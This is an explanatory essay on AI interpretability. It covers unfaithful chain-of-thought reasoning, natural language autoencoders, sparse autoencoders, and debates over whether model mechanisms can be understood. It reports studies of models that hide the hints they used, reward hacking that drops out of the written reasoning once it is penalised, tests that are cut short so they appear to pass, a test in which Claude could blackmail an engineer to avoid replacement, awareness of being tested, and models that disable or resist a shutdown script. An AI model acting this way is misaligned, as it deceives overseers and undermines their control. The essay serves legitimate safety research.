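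Both are right, but about different kinds of rival explanation. If two accounts of a network predict different results when an engineer edits it, the engineer needs to run an experiment that distinguishes between them before relying on either. But it is hard to see what more one account could get right if both predict the same result for every change anyone could make to the network's inputs or parts.

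## What models say about their own reasoning

Unlike a horse classifier, a language model can give a fluent explanation of its answer when a user asks for one. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers have trained copies of models to describe internal activations in English. All this text is easy to follow and usually fits what the model did, so if a coherent account were enough to explain a model, the text would largely explain language models.

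### Reasoning written before the answer

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Models that write out their steps get more questions right, and Šekrst and Geld suggest that this led people to treat the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. They cite two experiments from 2023 that weakened this assumption. Turpin and colleagues added a hint favouring a particular answer to the prompt. The hint influenced the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put errors into them. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it can't have depended on the missing or corrupted steps.

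Hint experiments work because the researcher knows one cause of the model's answer. If a model picks B without the hint and C with it, the hint caused the change, and a chain of thought that argues for C on other grounds omits that cause. A reader who believes that chain of thought will expect the model to pick C without the hint too. The account therefore fails Jacovi and colleagues' standard, but a reader can discover this only by trying the question without the hint.

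In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which routinely write long chains of thought, acknowledge the hints they use. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presents the work and calls such chains of thought a boon for safety researchers. But according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, it acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time.

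Explanations that models give after answering can be even less informative. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 per cent. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. The models would have chosen some of the wrong answers anyway, but the baseline of about 22 per cent is far too low to explain why they credited the expert so rarely.

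A model could still use the expert's opinion when its explanation doesn't mention the expert, so Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models. In the strongest case, a pattern in the activations almost perfectly identified the option the expert had named, and altering this pattern changed what the model was likely to write in its explanation. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the usual evidence is too weak to show whether these models have access to the real cause when they explain their answers.

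### Penalising a model for what it writes

Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for discussing shortcuts affected the model's chain of thought. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

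The 61 per cent is easy to misread. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model left out would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, but the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in vocabulary therefore probably came from the model writing less about each shortcut, or using other words for it.

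In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the chain of thought, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. Naru News reports that penalising a model's chain of thought reduced but did not end its cheating, and that the model stopped writing about the cheating that remained.

A penalty like this makes a model's account of itself more coherent but misleading. The chain of thought describes honest work and the solution passes the tests, so a reader who sees only these finds fewer contradictions than before.

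### When the answer needs the written steps

A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. This caught far more reward hacking than monitoring only its actions and outputs, even when the model doing the reading was weaker. For one trick, in which a model ended the tests early so that they appeared to pass, Naru News reports detection rates of 95 per cent with the reasoning and 60 per cent without it. If a model writes that it plans to skip the tests and then skips them, the monitor can flag it, but a chain of thought that doesn't mention the tests doesn't prove that the model ran them properly.

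The defence is stronger when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. A model can follow a hint without leaving any trace in the text, because doing so takes almost no work. But suppose a model that can't multiply 347 by 26 in one go writes that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 6 is 2,082, and adds them to get 9,022. In Lanham and colleagues' test, someone changes the second product to, say, 2,182 and lets the model finish. If it now answers 9,122, the chain of thought passes the test, because the answer depended on that line.

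Which tasks are too hard to do without written steps varies from model to model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, answer problems from a mathematics benchmark with just a number, so it had to do any working inside the network. A more capable model may need written steps for fewer tasks. Some models can also adjust their reasoning text when instructed to, and Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model.

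A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when every step in it is necessary. A model could write every line of a calculation that it needs and still leave out that it chose the method to score well with a grader. The multiplication test shows that the answer depended on a particular line, but it can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down.

### Turning activations into text

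Researchers can look at a model's activations to find influences that its written reasoning leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to translate activations into English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a prompt that asks it to describe an activation and contains a placeholder where a word would normally go. The researchers put the activation there, and the verbaliser writes a few short passages about it. The activation comes from one token (a word or part of a word) at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

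The second copy is the reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbaliser's description without seeing the activation, and calculates what the activation must have been. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2\right]$$

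The researchers compare this with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]}$$

For example, if the reconstructions have an average error of 0.08 and guessing the average would give 0.4, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each description has a correct activation as its target. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to the correct activation.

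Two untrained copies don't work, because the verbaliser has not been trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start alone explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Further training raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied.

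The formula for $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the style learned during it keep the text in English. But the warm start also means that the verbaliser learned how to describe a model's thinking from another model's guesses.

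### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They subtracted one reconstruction from the other and added the difference to Claude's own activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

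The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located its planning. The experiment also can't rule out that adding "mouse" to an activation simply makes "mouse" a more likely output.

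Another edit avoids that problem. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and added the difference to the activation, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't include "odd" or any number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers report that it does not seem to reproduce through the public version of the model.

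### Details that were never there

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain made-up details. Its descriptions of the carrot couplet included quotes that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as a line about a white jacket. When Claude processed a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the name of a chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were true more often than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They advise readers to look for themes and not to rely on single claims.

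Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, offers one reason for the inventions. Using an NLA released for Qwen-2.5-7B, another downloadable model, Dingeto replaced individual claims in its descriptions with false alternatives. This made a clear difference to the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims. The test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7 per cent. Dingeto also found that most of these details were barely present in the activation, so the verbaliser was adding particulars to a general idea of the text.

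Training can reduce invented claims that someone can check. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which another model compared the verbaliser's claims with the source text, and true claims were rewarded and false ones penalised. The claims became substantially more accurate, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the verbaliser's output became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims about the text, because nobody has a transcript of the model's internal reasoning to check the other claims against.

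### The clause that rides free

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In their invented example, a verbaliser produces a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that "it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first clause may be enough for the reconstruction. The second is then "riding free", as they put it, because deleting it or replacing it with a false one would not make the reconstruction worse.

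| Description of the state | Reconstruction | Expected result of suppressing the state |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry"; softens bad news | Good | Blunter bad news |
| Responds to "sorry" | Good | None stated |
| Responds to "sorry"; estimates the reader's social class | Good | Text less adapted to the reader's class |

The three descriptions imply different results if the state is suppressed, so suppressing it would show which is right, much as swapping Texas for California tested the account of the Dallas answer. The reconstruction score can't distinguish them, though the second clause would probably shift the reconstruction a little, since the reconstructor processes every word. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this but reply that the score would then credit the clause for moving the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the clause was true.

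Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which suggests that true descriptions tend to score better. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

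Šekrst and Geld take the second pattern as a sign that the score rewards closeness rather than truth, because a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike. This standard is too strict, because a description that wrongly names a Korean chronicle still correctly conveys that the text is about Korean history, and deleting the claim removes this information too. The score could therefore track truth roughly, at the level of themes. Their other two points are harder to answer. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although it should have fallen if the score penalised them much. Every deleted claim was also about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any clause about what a state does.

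Dingeto's toy experiments suggest that a false clause can help the reconstructor instead of merely going unpenalised. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes built from templates, so the correct description was always known. In all five ordinary runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code in which false statements helped the reconstructor recover the activation. A separately trained reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output still used the true statements but made much less use of the false ones.

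Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because a false statement remains false after translation and the reconstructor may still recognise it.

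### What independent checks can confirm

The researchers who invented NLAs use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then test them in other ways, rather than treating the reconstruction score as proof. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbaliser's text repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, Claude ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and gave the correct one, 491. The verbaliser's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

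Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but object that they are missing where people most want to use NLAs, such as finding out whether a model suspects that someone is testing it. In one Anthropic safety test, Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion. The verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but there is no record to show whether Claude believed this.

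Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that ought to affect whether Claude believes it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of testing if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. Measured awareness was higher in tests than in ordinary use, and it generally fell when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. It exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested. The measure is imprecise, since in the blackmail test it was lower than the share of transcripts in which Claude openly voiced suspicion.

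Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing exam-like formatting would produce the same results without any belief about being tested. This is a good objection to the comparison with ordinary use and to the rewritten questions, since both change the format. It is less convincing against a third experiment, which left the questions unchanged. The researchers took the difference between Claude's activations on two similar prompts, only one of which mentioned testing, and added or subtracted it while Claude worked. The verbaliser's text referred to testing more often when they added the difference and less often when they subtracted it. This suggests that the verbaliser can detect a representation of testing when one is there. It doesn't show that the representation affects what Claude does, which is what the people running the safety test need to know.

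Other studies support the claim that NLAs can identify what a state represents. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. A verbaliser described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and this revealed the word in most cases. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions named such a word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Copying can't explain this result, since the models hint at the word but never say it. That partly answers the usual objection to these methods, which the paper also notes, that a verbaliser may just rewrite the text the model is reading. However, a verbaliser might still guess the word from the hints.

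### Predicting what a change will do

An accurate description of what a state does should help a reader predict how the model will behave when something changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

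The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate from the original transcripts and proposed edits whether each edit would greatly change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult an NLA's descriptions of the first model's activations. The descriptions did not improve its accuracy, and neither did two other tools for reading activations. They improved some of its predictions but misled it about as much.

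One explanation is that Opus 4.8 is good at reading transcripts and had little left to learn. But the descriptions also rarely contained what it needed. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, yet when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This closely fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, because the descriptions identified what the model was representing and left the reader to guess what effect that had.

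Bazzani and Mossing found the same weakness using a misleading hint. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to determine the same thing from the verbaliser's text alone. The judge's accuracy rose early in the verbaliser's training but then levelled off, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. In two other tests, on the methods behind mathematical answers and the period in which a book was written, the descriptions became less informative late in training even as the reconstructions improved.

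The decline suggests that the training score rewards the wrong thing, which a better score might fix. The failure with the hint may be harder to fix. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even an accurate description of the activation would not show whether the square had caused the error.

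## Can people find and understand the mechanisms of large models?

Someone can check whether the black square caused Qwen3-8B's error by removing the square and asking again. To tell without doing that, they would have to know what the model does with the square, which is part of its mechanism. People have worked out at most fragments of any large model's mechanism. If an explanation has to give the mechanism, and people can't find it, nobody can explain anything a large language model produces.

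People who doubt that anyone can find and understand the mechanisms of large models have different reasons, which need different replies. A mechanism may be too large for anyone to grasp. Several incompatible accounts of it may fit every experiment, so nobody can tell which is right. Or its steps may depend on concepts that people don't have, so they wouldn't understand even a short, correct account.

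### A terabyte in a paragraph

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the size of advanced models makes them hard to explain. A model's weights fill terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If anyone could shrink the description that much, about a billionfold, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that worked as well. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to spot pedestrians in photographs, someone would have solved that problem ages ago.

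Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect a short description to leave out the unusual cases. A model needs much of its size to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers identified a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task, but these neurons worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

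This is a good argument against expecting a paragraph to stand in for the model, but a weaker one against explanations that are longer or cover less. Engineers can't hold a whole operating system in mind either, but they can look up the part they need, and different people know different parts. This is possible because programmers wrote the system in pieces that mostly do one job each and affect one another in limited ways. We need experiments to find out whether a trained network divides up like this.

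Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people can understand large models by studying their small parts, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They would study patterns across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. Researchers have used such patterns to make models more honest. But the claim that a pattern makes a model more honest is still a claim about the inside of the model, and researchers can test it by changing the pattern. So Hendrycks and Hiscott object mostly to studying small parts, rather than to looking for mechanisms.

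### Thirty million features

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for the ambitious goal. He wrote that watching how a model behaves can't rule out that it deceives people, because a deceptive model would behave well under observation. He compared this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Engineers can now find "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, only by trial and error, and Amodei argued that they might block whole classes of them if they could see inside the model. He bet that researchers would have a kind of MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

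Part of this confidence came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed because most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the patterns are

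$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When only $B$ is present, the two neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87. We can measure how strongly each concept is present by multiplying these activations by the numbers in its pattern and adding the results. This gives 1 for $B$ and −0.5 for both $A$ and $C$, so ignoring negative values leaves only $B$. When $A$ and $B$ are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and $A$ and $B$ get only 0.5 each. The packing therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Someone who studied only the first neuron would see it change for all three concepts and learn little.

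A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, called features, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

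The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it. Natural language autoencoders also rebuild activations, but from text rather than from features.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Amplifying the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3 per cent.

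The missing features affect how well the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on the autoencoder's features would leave out much of what made the original model better than one trained with far less computing power.

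### Why two teams changed course

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that larger autoencoders captured concepts that smaller ones missed, but the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing.

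The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. It had tried to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how accurate a useful reconstruction had to be. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called these measures "pretty mediocre" and admitted to learning little in the first half of 2024.

Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were also poor tools for removing knowledge from a model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

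Autoencoders did help researchers find things nobody had thought to look for. Some features seemed to be active only when a model could recall facts about the person or thing in a question. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't have one, or respond that it couldn't answer a simple question.

Google DeepMind gives other reasons why a complete account seems far off. Models now write long chains of thought, use tools and hold extended conversations, so a result may depend on thousands of runs of the network, with each word chosen somewhat randomly. Networks also compensate for damage. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for "Austin", but when a researcher deletes it, another component's contribution rises by 4. The score falls by only 1, so the researcher concludes that the deleted component hardly mattered.

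The team's overall impression is that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. All of the team's successes concerned the readable part. Hendrycks and Hiscott would say that the danger lies in the tail. Google DeepMind replies, in effect, that understanding the readable part is often enough.

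Its main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving, the model had unexpectedly stopped misbehaving, apparently because it recognised the tests. Lindsey's team tried to suppress this recognition by subtracting from the model's activations a pattern found by comparing just two prompts. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside the model, and none of the more elaborate methods did better.

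Google DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that the subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, in which case removing it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the pattern does. The simple method therefore saved work partly by leaving a question about the mechanism open.

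In another case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it plainly that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time. This is good evidence that confusion explained Gemini's behavior in this situation. The explanation doesn't carry over to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

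Anthropic's team changed direction for a partly opposite reason. Lindsey reports that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because methods like the one used on Gemini may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they did so.

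DeepMind's researchers stopped pursuing a complete account partly because simple methods, including reading what models write, worked better than they had expected. Anthropic's researchers also stopped, partly because they expect reading what models write to work less well and need a way to look inside models now.

### Several accounts of one network

Even with unlimited time, a person would still have to decide which account of a network was correct. In the tiny network that Méloux, Portet and colleagues searched, 85 circuits and two methods qualified as explanations. That result depends on loose criteria. A circuit counted even if the whole network normally relied on something else, and a method counted if its steps matched at least one set of places in the network. Stricter criteria might leave fewer candidates, but nobody knows how many a large model would have.

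Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher has to say which activations correspond to which step. Most researchers allow only simple mappings, in which each step corresponds to a pattern like $A$, $B$ or $C$ above. Sutter and colleagues showed that if mappings of any complexity are allowed, almost any algorithm that solves the network's task will match the network.

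A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer merely copies two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and later layers work out whether exactly one of them is 1. Someone claims, wrongly, that the copying layer has already worked this out. Let $s$ be 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing $s$ and $x_1$ is enough to recover $x_2$, so the claimant can relabel every state of the layer:

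| What the layer contains ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Relabelled as ($s$, $x_1$) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

To test the claim, a researcher starts with both inputs at 1, so that $s$ is 0, and changes $s$ to 1 while leaving $x_1$ alone. The new label (1, 1) stands for a layer that contains 1 and 0. When the researcher puts those numbers into the layer, the network outputs 1, as the claim predicts. The claim also passes this test from each of the other rows. It passes despite being false because the relabelling does the calculation that the claimant attributes to the layer.

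A simple mapping would have exposed it. Suppose the claimant may only take a weighted sum of the two copied numbers and say that $s$ is 1 when the sum exceeds a cut-off $c$. The four rows then require

$$0 \le c \qquad w_1 > c \qquad w_2 > c \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le c$$

The two middle conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ greater than $2c$, which is at least $c$, so the last condition can't hold.

Sutter and colleagues' proof therefore depends on allowing complicated mappings. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, as the copying layer does. In one experiment, they found a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and models with random weights that couldn't do the task.

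Researchers can avoid the trick by allowing only simple mappings, but they then need evidence that networks represent concepts so simply. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats that claim as a hypothesis. It also lists instability among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. Training one twice on the same model, from different random starting points, can produce different features.

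Researchers can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some seemed to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The risk grows with the number of candidates tested. If someone searches 30 million features for one that is active when a model lies, and each useless feature has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test, about 30 useless features will pass.

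Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. This should remove many false findings, and the remaining explanations may agree on what matters. For example, two explanations of a lender's network may disagree about which neurons carry out a step but agree that the score depends on ethnic origin, which is what the woman who was refused the loan wants to know.

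### Concepts that people may not have

Nanda and colleagues could make sense of the addition network because it uses trigonometry that mathematicians already knew. If it had used unknown mathematics, the same experiments might have produced only a list of puzzling patterns.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, and they acknowledge that mechanistic research depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn for generalising, which means using regularities in the training data to handle new inputs. The principle doesn't cover memorised answers, and they allow that some networks rely on faulty rules of thumb.

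The principle concerns what people could understand, which may be more than they understand now. People can learn new concepts, and Ayonrinde has proposed teaching them the ones that machines use. Allowing for such learning makes the conjecture more believable but harder to refute, because a defender can always say that people who fail to understand a mechanism need better teaching or more time. This is awkward for two writers who insist that explanations of networks be falsifiable.

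In a fair test, researchers would set the conditions in advance. They could choose several tasks on which a network clearly generalises, give people the best available account of its mechanism and as much training as a specialist gets, and ask them to predict the effects of changing particular parts of the network. A computer program would get the same information and try to predict the same effects. If the program did well and the people did no better than guessing on task after task, this would count against the principle, because there would be something to learn that people could not learn. If both failed, the account might be wrong.

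The long tail of messy rules would also count against it if removing those rules ruined a network's performance on new inputs. The rules would then be part of how the network generalises, and nobody could set them aside as exceptions. Sparse autoencoders do damage a model's predictions, but this is only weak evidence, because they may have missed structure that a better method would find.

### Neurons that proved easier to read

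In late 2026 several researchers argued that the autoencoders had been solving the wrong problem. The best-known muddled neuron came from InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah's team found the curve detectors. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on that network, now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). People already have the concept of a V shape, but nobody had thought to try it as an explanation.

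The post in question is Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which describes itself as a working hypothesis. Cammarata rebuilt InceptionV1 with later improvements in design but the same size and training images. By Cammarata's judgement, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained a mystery. (Neurons in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the count treats the two separately.)

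In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and different standards, so comparing them exaggerates what researchers have learned since. Such figures also depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata regards this as reasonable growth from a single starting point, but a stricter judge might count it as more than one job.

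*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers a more precise reason why neurons had looked muddled. Researchers had mostly asked what activates a neuron, not what it then contributes to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for text about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

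A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as earlier researchers had found, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. If a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, and the second model is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage, the model will pick out about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and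 only about one of those will activate the neuron.

Another of their tests is more convincing. When they silenced a neuron and put back values predicted from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, at least for strong activations. When they deleted the weakest 92 per cent of activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that at any moment there is much less to explain than the number of neurons implies.

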